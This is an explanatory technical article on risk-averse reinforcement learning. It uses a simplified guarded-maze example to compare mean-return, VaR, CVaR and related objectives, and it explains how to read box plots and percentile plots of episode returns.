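# Training reinforcement-learning agents against rare catastrophic events by optimising the lower tail of returns

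## Why an agent trained for the average return accepts rare disasters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The usual aim is the highest average reward. A program that drives a car, for example, can achieve a very high average and still crash on rare occasions. Risk-averse reinforcement learning changes the aim, and one widely used form trains the program to do as well as possible in its worst runs, the lower tail of its results.

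The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, such as its position in a maze or the distance to the car ahead, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly at random, and gives the agent a number called the reward. A cost is a negative reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a small problem the policy can be a table listing an action for each state, but in larger problems it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. An episode is one complete run from start to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected in it. Many researchers discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifteen steps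 ahead counts as 0.86.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the same policy's return can vary between episodes, so a training objective has to reduce a distribution of returns to one number. The standard choice is the mean. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and treats this as an instance of the older principle of maximising expected utility. An agent with only this goal is risk-neutral.

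Most training methods reach for the goal with a value function, a policy gradient or a mixture of the two. A value function gives, for each state, the mean return still to come if the agent carries on with a given policy. The agent estimates these values from experience and then favours actions that lead to states of high value. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly. It runs a batch of episodes, compares each return with a baseline such as the batch average, and shifts the policy so that the actions in the better episodes become more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. For N episodes with returns Rᵢ, a baseline b and policy parameters θ, the shift follows the direction

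(1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Both tools work with averages. A state from which the agent always collects 5 has the same value as a state from which it collects 15 or loses 5 on the toss of a coin.

### What the mean does with a disaster

An expected return is the sum of the possible returns, each multiplied by its probability. A loss of size L that occurs with probability p therefore lowers the expected return by p × L. For example, a loss of 6,400 in one episode out of a thousand lowers it by 6.4, the same amount as a loss of 6.4 in every episode. A risk-neutral agent will accept the risk of the rare loss in exchange for any sure gain larger than p × L.

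Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, objected that agents trained with an earlier method accounted for catastrophes only through their effect on the expected objective. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, start from the same weakness and name healthcare, finance, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where it matters.

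We can calculate this trade-off exactly in a small maze, simplified from the Guarded Maze, a test problem in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). The agent receives a reward of 16 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A short path of 6 steps passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. If the guard is there, the agent loses an additional random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32, so small losses are the most common but very large ones are possible. A long path of 14 steps has no guard. The agent must choose a path without seeing whether the guard is there.

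The published maze is messier. Its agent moves through a continuous 8 × 8 space, starts at a random point and drifts a little at every step, and an episode ends after 160 steps if the agent has not reached the goal. It also stops charging for steps after the first 32. The simplified maze leaves all this out and takes its two path lengths from a later, grid-based version by Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*. The mean returns are then

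short path: 16 − 6 − 0.2 × 32 = 3.6

long path: 16 − 14 = 2.

The long path always returns 2. The short path returns 3.6 on average, though the agent rarely receives that amount in any one episode. It collects 10 in four episodes out of five, and in the other it meets the guard and ends, on average, at −22. An agent that maximises the mean return still takes the short path, because the expected payment to the guard is 6.4 per episode, less than the penalty of 8 for the detour's 8 extra steps. It would keep taking the short path unless the guard appeared in more than 25% of episodes or the mean payment per encounter rose above 40.

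Maximising the mean is the right aim where losses add up and someone can absorb them. In the maze, the short path gives the lower return only when the guard is there and takes more than 8, which happens in about 16% of episodes. Over a thousand episodes, an agent collects about 3,600 on average by the short path and 2,000 by the long one. The standard deviation of the short path's return is 19.2 per episode, or roughly 600 over the thousand, so the short path comes out ahead in total more than 99 times in 100. The argument against maximising the mean is that later gains cannot make up for some losses, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Mead and colleagues therefore recommend attention to the worst outcomes in safety-critical applications, or where catastrophic failure is possible. They do not extend this recommendation to reinforcement learning in general.

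Trained agents behave as expected from the arithmetic. In the published maze, Greenberg and colleagues trained one agent by ordinary policy gradient, and it learned the short path. In testing, its return averaged 4 over all episodes and −63 over the worst 5%. They trained another agent with their own method, which targets the worst 5% of episodes, and it took the longer path. Its mean return was two points lower, but its worst episodes were far less severe.

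In other versions of the maze, the guard doesn't change the average return, so training on that average gives an agent no reason to avoid the guard. In the grid version of Mead and colleagues, the goal gives a reward of 10 and the guard adds a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 30. The short path has a mean return of 4 and the long one −4, the same as without the guard. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) tests planning methods, which search ahead through simulated moves, in a maze whose guard adds anything from −60 to +60. UCT, a standard planner that chooses moves by average return, had a catastrophe count of 61.7, while the paper's two risk-sensitive planners had 1.32 and 0.

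### Chance, ignorance and attack

An agent could know the maze perfectly, including the 20% and the 32, and still not know whether the guard is there today. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) explains that its defining property is that more information does not reduce it. Further training will not make the guard predictable, so it can only change whether the agent walks past. Optimising the lower tail of returns mainly addresses bad outcomes of this sort, in an environment whose probabilities the agent knows or can learn.

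An agent can also fail because it does not know the environment. If it has walked the short path ten times without meeting the guard, which has about a one in nine chance of happening, it may well conclude that the path is safe. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes this epistemic uncertainty to insufficient training data, so here more experience does help. The uncertainty is greatest in regions the agent has barely explored, according to *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), whose agent calls on an expert when its uncertainty is high. Greenberg and colleagues use "epistemic" differently, for variation in the environment's conditions, so the guard in their example counts as epistemic uncertainty, although it would usually be classed as chance.

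Deliberate attack is another matter again. If an opponent could post the guard after watching which way the agent went, the figure of 20% would mean nothing. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) sorts attacks by what the opponent tampers with: the agent's actions, its rewards, the states, or the workings of the environment. Since past frequencies are no guide to what an opponent will do next, the usual defence drops probabilities and prepares for the worst disturbance within some permitted set. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, writes the objective as

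max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ),

where J is the expected return of policy π under disturbance δ. Protection against chance gives no guarantee here. A policy that copes with random sensor noise could still fail on inputs that an algorithm has crafted to mislead it, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. The traffic does run the other way, though: an artificial opponent in training can be a useful way to prepare an agent for ordinary bad luck.

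### When the rare event is missing from the data

The comparison of 3.6 with 2 used the true probabilities, but a learning agent has only the episodes it has run, which may not include a rare event. Greenberg and colleagues, for example, train on batches of 400 episodes. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each episode, about two-thirds of such batches will not contain it (0.999^400 ≈ 0.67).

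The agent can also get the mean itself wrong. Suppose a trapdoor replaces the guard, opening in one episode out of a thousand and subtracting 10,000 from the return. The short path's true mean is then 10 − 10 = 0, so a risk-neutral agent should take the long path, which always returns 2. If the agent runs batches of 400 episodes on the short path, the trapdoor stays shut in 67% of them and the path looks to be worth 10. In another 27% it opens exactly once, and the estimate falls to 10 − 10,000/400 = −15. Every batch of this size gives an estimate at least 10 away from the true mean. The errors cancel over many batches, but a policy gradient method updates the policy after each one, so most updates push the agent towards the trapdoor and the rest push it away much harder.

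How much this matters depends on how rare the event is relative to the length of training. The maze agents of Greenberg and colleagues trained for 250 batches, or 100,000 episodes in all. An agent that kept to the short path throughout would fall through the trapdoor about a hundred times, which gives it noisy but usable evidence of the danger. If the trapdoor opened once in a million episodes, the same amount of training would pass without a fall nine times out of ten. In those runs, the trapdoor would still be a random hazard of the environment, but the agent would have no experience of it to learn from.

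A shortage of extreme episodes harms estimates of the tail more than estimates of the mean. In the simplified maze, roughly one short-path episode in a thousand brings a payment above 170. These episodes contribute only 0.2 to the guard's expected charge of 6.4, so an estimate of the mean is still fairly accurate without them. Their absence distorts an estimate of how bad the worst episodes are, because that estimate depends heavily on extreme payments, and the worst 1% of a 400-episode batch is only four episodes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) describes the same problem, with fewer relevant observations available as the risk becomes more extreme.

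In published test problems, the rare events tend to be common enough to show up in training. In the driving task of Greenberg and colleagues, the car ahead makes an emergency stop with probability 0.002 at each of its 20 decisions per episode, so about 4% of episodes, or some sixteen in a batch of 400, contain at least one emergency stop. Their server-management task has a sudden peak in demand about once in 72 one-hour episodes, so 400 full-length episodes would contain five or six peaks. The accidents that worry the operator of a real vehicle or a power grid may be thousands of times rarer. Pan and colleagues criticised an earlier risk-constrained method because it estimated risk from sampled episodes, which might never include an adverse outcome. Changing the objective does not solve this problem, because the objective is calculated only from the returns that were sampled. Much of the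 work on rare disasters therefore goes into making them more common in training than in reality.

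## Choosing what to maximise: mean, minimum, quantile or tail average

An agent trained on many rare events still needs a quantity to maximise. Designers who think the mean gives too little weight to catastrophes often say they want to raise the "lower bound" of the returns, which can refer to four different quantities. Below, G is the return of one episode under a fixed policy.

### Four things called a lower bound

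Of the four objectives, only the smallest possible return, min G, is a strict lower bound on the return. On the long path of the maze it is 2. The short path has no finite minimum, because an exponentially distributed payment has no upper limit. An agent that maximises the minimum therefore takes the long path, and would do so even if the guard turned up once in a billion episodes. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues that worst-case objectives can be overly conservative in this way, giving up performance in nearly all cases for a very unlikely one. The smallest return in a sample cannot replace the true minimum, because it depends on the number of episodes as well as on the policy. The worst of 400 short-path episodes averages about −149, and the worst of 100,000 about −325.

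The value at risk, or VaR, is a low quantile of the return:

VaR_α(G) = inf { x : P(G ≤ x) ≥ α }.

On the short path the agent pays the guard more than x with probability 0.2 × e^(−x/32). This equals 0.05 when x = 32 × ln 4 ≈ 44.4, so at α = 0.05 the VaR is 10 − 44.4 = −34.4.

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Writers on finance also call it expected shortfall. A definition that works for every distribution is

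CVaR_α(G) = max over y of { y − E[(y − G)⁺]/α },

where (y − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of y, or zero if it does not. The formula goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, who used it to find the VaR and optimise the CVaR in one calculation. Raising y by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, and adds P(G < y)/α times as much to the penalty. The best y is therefore the point below which a fraction α of episodes falls, which is the VaR. On the short path with α = 0.05, the expression in braces is −93.6 at y = 0 and −74.4 at y = −60, and it peaks at −66.4 when y = −34.4. The CVaR is then exactly 32 below the VaR, because a payment that has already passed 44.4 goes on to exceed it by another 32 on average.

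The fourth quantity is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, E[G] − kσ. With k = 2, the short path scores 3.6 − 2 × 19.2 = −34.8. If returns were normally distributed, about 2.3% of episodes would end below that point, but in the maze 4.9% do. The measure also has a worse fault, which *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023) points out for the variance. It penalises unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. For example, a policy that returns 2 in 90% of episodes and 102 in the rest never does worse than one that always returns 2, yet with k = 1 it scores 12 − 30 = −18, while the constant policy scores 2.

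The VaR and CVaR of the short path change with α as follows, while both are always 2 on the long path.

| α | VaR, short path | CVaR, short path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −85.9 | −117.9 |
| 0.05 | −34.4 | −66.4 |
| 0.1 | −12.2 | −44.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −22 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −2.8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.6 |

When α is above 0.2, the worst fraction α of episodes includes every meeting with the guard plus some ordinary episodes that return 10, and the CVaR is 10 − 6.4/α. The short path is therefore better under CVaR only when α exceeds 0.8, whereas under VaR it is better once α exceeds about 0.156.

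Many papers, including that of Greenberg and colleagues, use a simpler definition of the CVaR, the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions, but on the short path 80% of episodes return exactly 10. At α = 0.5 the VaR is therefore 10, every episode is at or below it, and the simpler definition gives the plain mean of 3.6. The correct CVaR is −2.8, so an agent using the simpler definition would take the short path past the guard. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several such definitions and shows that they can differ when the distribution has jumps. With N sampled returns, sorting them and averaging exactly the worst αN avoids the problem.

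Notation can also cause confusion. Papers that work with costs use the upper tail, and some write 0.95 for what is 0.05 here. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions in formulas a few lines apart.

### What a quantile leaves out

At α = 0.2, the short path's VaR is 10 whether the guard charges 32 or 32 million on average. At α = 0.05, adding 1,000 to every charge above 44.4 leaves the VaR at −34.4 but lowers the CVaR to −1,066.4. An agent that maximises VaR has no incentive to avoid the larger charges, because VaR depends only on where the tail begins.

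Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, also reject VaR because it is not coherent. Coherence is a set of four requirements on a risk measure. Restated for returns, they are:

- If one policy does at least as well as another whatever happens, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score.
- Doubling every return doubles the score.
- The score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

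The mean, the minimum and the CVaR meet all four conditions. The mean minus a multiple of the spread fails the first, as the policy with the occasional 102 showed. VaR fails the last. For example, with α = 0.25, two independent short-path episodes each have a VaR of 10, so the VaR of their total should be at least 20. It is only about 6.9, because the guard turns up in at least one of the two episodes with probability 36%, which is more than α.

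Acerbi and Tasche describe a bank whose branches each look safe by their own VaR, although the bank as a whole does not. A fleet operator who certifies vehicles one at a time could likewise judge each one safe when the fleet as a whole is not. Coherence also makes portfolio problems easier to solve, because it rules out local optima that are not global. Most of this benefit disappears when the problem is to train a neural network, because returns depend on its parameters in far more complicated ways than a portfolio's value depends on its holdings.

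CVaR is not the only coherent choice. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, describes a whole family, the spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of the return with weights φ(u):

M_φ(G) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u(G) du.

A risk measure that is a weighted average of the quantiles of returns is coherent exactly when the weights are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never increase as the outcomes get better. CVaR meets these conditions, giving weight 1/α to every quantile up to α and none to the rest. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on worse outcomes. Acerbi finds no financial argument for preferring one coherent set of weights over another, and leaves the choice to the investor's attitude to risk.

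The entropic risk measure works differently. It passes the return through an exponential, with a parameter β > 0 that sets the aversion to risk:

ERM_β(G) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)].

For the short path this comes to 10 − (1/β) ln(0.8 + 0.2/(1 − 32β)), provided β is below 1/32. The score is 1.0 at β = 0.01, −5.2 at β = 0.02 and −48.6 at β = 0.03. From β = 1/32 (0.03125) onwards it is minus infinity, because the factor e^(βx) then grows at least as fast as the probability of a payment of size x shrinks. This would be true even if the guard were there only one day in a million. The limit also depends on the units, and would fall to 1/3,200 if the reward were in cents instead of dollars. Petrik argues that the measure is often impractical because β depends on the scale of the rewards and is hard to interpret, although the measure has a property that makes it unusually convenient for computing values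 step by step. A related measure, the entropic value at risk, is the maximum over β of ERM_β(G) + (ln α)/β. It is coherent and never higher than the CVaR. On the short path at α = 0.05 it is about −131.

### The tail average as a mean under worse odds

The CVaR has a second formula, known as its dual form:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of E[ξG], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. The CVaR is the lowest mean return under any reweighting that increases no probability by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.05, this reweighting makes the worst 5% of episodes twenty times as likely and gives the rest zero probability. At α = 0.5, it doubles the guard's probability from 20% to 40%, which gives a mean of 10 − 0.4 × 32 = −2.8, as in the table. At α = 0.8, it raises the guard's probability to 25%, the level at which a risk-neutral agent would stop taking the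 short path.

The dual form shows that CVaR, which measures bad luck within a model, also gives a guarantee when the model is wrong. If no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real mean return is at least the simulated CVaR. Suppose a simulator puts the guard in the maze in 1% of episodes when the true figure is 20%. The simulated CVaR of the short path at α = 0.05 is 10 − 0.01 × 32/0.05 = 3.6, which equals its real mean return. The guarantee covers only the mean. The worst 5% of real episodes still average −66.4, and an agent that maximised the simulated CVaR would walk past the guard.

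In an environment with many steps, the limit of 1/α applies to the whole episode. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that the CVaR equals the worst-case mean when an opponent may multiply the transition probabilities at each step, as long as the product of its factors along any path stays within 1/α. With α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the opponent could double the probability of each of four bad transitions in a row (2⁴ = 16), but not five (2⁵ = 32). They contrast this with a stricter kind of robustness in which the worst can happen at every step. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a training method on the same equivalence. It is one of several methods that use an opponent to prepare the agent for errors in its model.

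However, the reweighting multiplies existing probabilities, so it affects only events whose probability is above zero, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. If the simulator has no guard, the short path has a CVaR of 10 at every α, and no amount of risk aversion will steer the agent away from it.

### Would the right price make the mean enough?

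An economist might argue for changing the reward instead of the objective. If losing 100 is more than ten times as bad as losing 10, the reward should penalise it accordingly, and the agent can still maximise the mean. Multiplying the guard's payments by anything above 1.25 would send a risk-neutral agent down the long path. For α of 0.2 or more, maximising the CVaR is equivalent, since 10 − 6.4/α is the mean return with every payment multiplied by 1/α.

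Expected-utility theory supports this objection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the mean of some utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds one more axiom and gives the conditions under which maximising an expected sum of rewards captures everything meant by a goal.

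CVaR violates one of the original axioms, independence, which requires that mixing the same third gamble into two options does not change the choice between them. Suppose 6% of episodes end at −10,000 before the agent reaches the fork in the maze, whatever it does. Those episodes now make up all of the worst 5%, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is −10,000 on either path and the agent no longer has any reason to avoid the guard. An agent that maximised the mean would choose as before, provided the rewards correctly reflected how bad the losses were.

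The theorems don't guarantee, though, that an ordinary reward can express the right penalty. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that adding up rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that rewards that depend only on the current step cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks. If a robot's budget covers one repair but not two, for example, the right penalty for the second accident depends on whether the first has happened. The designer can get round this by having the agent keep a running total, so the result restricts how the penalty can be written but doesn't refute the objection. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the more basic doubt that a single reward rules out goals whose outcomes nobody can compare or trade off.

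CVaR is closer to expected utility than its violation of the independence axiom suggests. For a fixed threshold y, y − (y − G)⁺/α is an ordinary utility function. Returns above y add no utility, and each unit below y reduces utility by 1/α. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use this to split the problem in two, searching for the best policy at a given threshold and then for the best threshold. CVaR differs from expected utility because its threshold changes with the policy.

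In practice, designers do not know how large a penalty to assign to a catastrophe. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. They considered a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked, and calculated the crash risk at which each reward function rates driving and parking equally. For instance, if arriving is worth 1, parking 0 and crashing −9, the two rate equally at nine successful trips per crash. On 10 km trips, that means a car that crashes every 95 km rates as well as a parked one. To raise that distance to a million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 times the reward for arriving.

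Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would permit 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, although one of the nine came from a racing game and was never meant for real roads. This is evidence that people set penalties for disasters badly, but it doesn't show that they are unable to set them well. Knox and colleagues intend their calculation as a way to find and correct such errors.

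A tail objective would not have fixed those rewards. With the same values of 1, 0 and −9, an agent that maximises the mean will drive if it crashes on fewer than one trip in ten, and one that maximises the CVaR at α = 0.05 will drive if it crashes on fewer than one in 200. The limit is lower because the CVaR gives the worst 5% of outcomes 20 times the weight they have in the mean. Even with a standard twenty times stricter, the most cautious of the nine would still be too lenient by a factor of 100. The choice of α sets how heavily a disaster counts relative to its size in the reward, so the sizes have to be roughly right to begin with.

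The other reply to the economist concerns noise. Suppose the agent runs 400 episodes on the short path and compares the result with the long path's return of 2. The sample mean has a standard error of 0.96 and the true gap is 1.6, so the agent would pick the wrong path in about one batch in twenty. An estimate of the CVaR at α = 0.05 has a standard error of about 10, but the gap is 68, so the comparison almost never goes wrong. This advantage depends on the hazard showing up in every batch. If the trapdoor never opens in a batch, the mean and the CVaR both come out at 10, and neither reveals the hazard. Greenberg and colleagues point out that tail training also discards data. The usual method learns only from the worst αN of N episodes, which cuts its sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α compared with risk-neutral training.

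Maximising the mean return is appropriate when we know how heavily to penalise each loss and have plenty of data. A car maker or a hospital seldom has both, so a tail objective is a reasonable hedge against underestimating rare losses. Its usefulness still depends on how well the reward function represents those losses.

### Caps, mixtures and the choice of α

A designer can also keep the mean as the objective and add a constraint. The simplest is a cap on the probability of failure: maximise E[G] subject to P(G < f) ≤ δ, where returns below f count as failures. With f = −50, the short path fails in 3.1% of episodes, so the agent can take it under a cap of 5% but not under a cap of 1%. The cap is easy to explain to a regulator, and it is the natural choice when all failures are equally bad. When some are worse than others, it has the same weakness as VaR, because it ignores how far returns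 fall below the threshold. If the failed episodes in the maze averaged −82,000 instead of −82, the short path would still satisfy the 5% cap.

Setting a minimum for the CVaR is stricter than setting the same minimum for the VaR, because the CVaR never exceeds the VaR. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), on four-legged robots, uses this fact. If the CVaR at level α is at least 0, the return falls below 0 in at most a fraction α of episodes, and the severity of those failures is also limited. Keeping failures to that fraction of episodes does not guarantee that the CVaR is at least 0.

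*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps costs separate from rewards and limits the tail of the costs. If the guard's payment is treated as such a cost, with a cap of 10 per episode, the short path's average cost of 6.4 is within the cap, but its average over the worst 5% of episodes is 76.4. Algorithms usually enforce such a cap by subtracting a multiple of the excess from the objective and adjusting the multiplier until the policy meets the cap.

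That makes the cap similar to a weighted sum, (1 − w) E[G] + w CVaR_α(G), where the designer picks the weight directly. In the maze with α = 0.05, any w above 0.023 makes the long path better. The sum is a spectral measure, and so coherent. Unlike the pure tail average, it also depends on returns outside the tail. A policy that always returns 2 has the same CVaR at α = 0.05 as one that returns 2 in a tenth of episodes and 12 in the others. Rigter showed that several policies can share the best CVaR in this way, and gave an algorithm that picks the one with the highest mean among them. His algorithm never accepts a lower CVaR for a higher mean, whereas maximising the weighted sum does if the mean rises enough.

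Greenberg and colleagues report that researchers often use values of α between 0.01 and 0.05. If a loss L occurs with probability p ≤ α, an agent that maximises the CVaR will accept a guaranteed loss of up to pL/α to avoid it, which is 1/α times the expected loss. An α of 0.2 therefore suits a designer who would accept five times the expected loss, but not twenty, better than 0.05 does. In the dual form, 1/α can also be read as the factor by which the simulator may have understated the probability of a danger.

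Limited data, however, favour a larger α, since a smaller one leaves fewer episodes to learn from. It is also better to choose α before training than to expect one policy to serve every risk level. One widely used kind of policy tracks its own risk level as it goes, and Godbout and Durand constructed an environment in which no single policy of this kind is optimal from every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

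Some recent work lets α vary. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* adapts it with a bandit, a simple learner that tries several options and comes to favour those that give the best results. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) treats it as drifting when conditions change. If α is fixed, a designer can check where the preferred policy changes. In the maze it changes only at 0.8, so a designer choosing between 0.05 and 0.01 can take the larger value and keep five times as many episodes.

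## Reading box plots and percentile plots of episode returns

Many different sets of returns can give a CVaR of −66.4, so a designer should look at the returns as well as the CVaR. To collect them, a tester freezes the policy, runs it for N fresh episodes and records each return. Box plots and percentile plots are two ways of drawing these N returns. The box plot is more familiar, but most of it describes the middle half of the episodes, where rare disasters do not appear.

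### The box plot

The box in a box plot runs from the lower quartile, which has a quarter of the returns below it, to the upper quartile, which has a quarter above it, with a line across the box at the median. The box's height is the interquartile range, or IQR. Under the usual rule, the whiskers extend from the box to the furthest returns within 1.5 IQRs of it, and each return beyond them is drawn as a dot, called an outlying point. Some plots instead extend the whiskers to the smallest and largest returns, or to fixed percentiles such as the 2nd and 98th, so the caption should name the rule.

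Suppose the tester runs 1,000 episodes on each path of the maze. About 800 of the short-path episodes return exactly 10. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile are therefore all 10, and the box shrinks to a line. The IQR is 0, so the whiskers have no length. Each of the roughly 200 episodes with a guard appears as an outlier, in a column from just under 10 to about −180. The long path appears as a line at 2 with no outliers.

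People often hide outlying points to tidy a plot. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, draws them by default but has a setting that turns them off. With the points hidden, the maze plot shows only one line at 10 and another at 2, and the short path looks better in every respect. The plot can also depend on the software version. According to Matplotlib's *Changes in 1.5.2*, earlier versions extended the whiskers to the smallest and largest values whenever the three quartiles were equal, but later versions don't by default. An older version would therefore draw a long whisker down to the worst episode, where a newer one draws only dots.

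If the guard appeared more often, say in 30% of episodes, the short path would have a proper box, with a lower quartile of 4.2 and a lower whisker ending near −4.6. But about 19% of episodes would still fall below the whisker and be plotted as outliers. For a normal distribution, the same rule marks only about 0.7% of values as outliers, which may be why readers tend to treat such points as oddities.

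Running more episodes makes the column of dots denser without making it easier to read. Hofmann, Kafadar and Wickham (2011) point out in *Letter-value plots* that the number of outlying points grows in proportion to the sample, while the box plot still gives no estimates for the tail. Their letter-value plot adds boxes beyond the quartiles, at the eighths, sixteenths and so on, until too few data remain for a reliable estimate. On the short path, the lower edges of the extra boxes would be at about −5, −27, −49 and −72, and only the returns beyond the last box would appear as dots.

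Another remedy is to draw a separate box for episodes with the rare event. Greenberg and colleagues did this for their server-management task, separating episodes with a sudden peak in demand from those without one. In the maze, the box for episodes with a guard would run from −34.4 to 0.8, with a median of −12.2 and a lower whisker reaching to about −87. However, a box doesn't show whether its event happens once in a thousand episodes or in most of them, so the caption has to give the frequency.

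### The percentile plot

A percentile plot keeps every return. The tester sorts the N returns from worst to best and plots the k-th smallest at the horizontal position k/N. The height of the curve at 5% is then the estimated VaR at α = 0.05. With unlimited episodes, the short path's curve in the maze would be

Q(u) = 10 + 32 ln(5u) for u up to 0.2, and 10 from there on,

where u is the percentile written as a fraction. The long path's curve is flat at 2.

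| Percentile | Short path | Long path | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −86 | 2 | −88 |
| 5% | −34 | 2 | −36 |
| 10% | −12 | 2 | −14 |
| 15.6% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% and above | 10 | 2 | +8 |

The same plot also gives the mean return, which is the average height of the whole curve, and the CVaR, which is the average height of the part to the left of α.

The main practical drawback of a percentile plot is that the tail takes up little room. On a plot 10 cm wide, the worst 5% of episodes occupy 5 mm. Greenberg and colleagues therefore plot the lower tail on its own in the body of their paper and the full distribution in an appendix. Readers need both, because an enlarged plot of the worst 10% in the maze would show higher returns for the long path throughout, but not what the agent gives up by taking it.

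### Curves that cross and curves that do not

The two curves in the maze cross at 15.6%. To the right of the crossing, the short path is higher, by 8 points for 80% of episodes and by less between 15.6% and 20%, and the area between the curves is 6.58. To the left, the long path is higher and the area is 4.98. The cautious policy therefore removes the left tail but scores 8 points less in most episodes, and its mean return is lower by 1.6, the difference between the two areas.

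The areas also explain why the preferred path changes at 15.6% under VaR but at 80% under CVaR. VaR depends only on the heights of the curves at a single percentile, so the preference changes where they cross. Because CVaR depends on the areas under the curves up to α, the short path is preferred only once its gains after the crossing exceed its loss in the tail. At α = 0.8 those gains reach 4.98, which equals the loss.

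One policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its curve is at least as high at every percentile and higher at some. The dominant policy does at least as well on the mean, the minimum, the VaR and CVaR at every α, every spectral measure, and the mean of any utility that never falls as the return rises, so the choice between the two policies does not depend on α.

In the published maze, Greenberg and colleagues trained one agent with the standard tail method, and its mean return and its CVaR at α = 0.05 were both −32. The two can be equal only if the returns hardly vary, so its percentile curve is a flat line at −32. The agent had learned to avoid the guard but never reached the goal, and the total penalty for steps is capped at 32 points. No policy that avoids the guard can return less than −32, so one that also reaches the goal does at least as well at every percentile.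 In a box plot, the failed agent's returns would appear as a line with no outliers.

Even when the curves cross, the choice of path may not depend on α. If the guard's mean payment were 45 instead of 32, the short path would still have the higher return at 83% of the percentiles, but the long path would have the better CVaR at every α, including α = 1, where CVaR is the mean.

A percentile plot also doesn't show which episodes went badly, because the tester sorts each policy's returns separately. A car that crashes only in fog and one that crashes only in rain could have identical curves. To find such differences, the tester must run both policies through the same random events and compare them episode by episode. Greenberg and colleagues show such a comparison from their driving task, where every agent follows a leading car through the same series of decelerations. The risk-neutral agent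 hits the leading car, while the agent trained with their method keeps a safe distance.

### How far to trust the left end

The left end of the curve depends on very few episodes. With 100 episodes, the usual estimate of the 5th percentile is the fifth-smallest return. The number of returns below the true 5th percentile follows a binomial distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.2. This number is between 1 and 9 with probability 96.6%, which puts the true percentile between the smallest and the tenth-smallest return. Those two returns therefore form a 95% confidence interval, whatever the distribution of returns.

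On the short path they average about −104 and −14, on either side of the true value of −34.4. With 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from the 37th-smallest return to the 64th-smallest, about −44 to −27. Hofmann and colleagues likewise warn that detailed estimates of the tail may be unreliable with fewer than 200 observations.

Estimates of the 1st percentile need even more data. In 37% of tests with 100 episodes, no return falls below the true 1st percentile, so those tests cannot put a lower limit on it. It takes 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one return that low. Failures much rarer than this need other kinds of test.

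The most worrying error is a sample that makes the tail look better than it is. Greenberg and colleagues prove a limit on this error as a step in a longer argument. For any policy, the probability that the estimated α-quantile lies above the true β-quantile, with β > α, is at most

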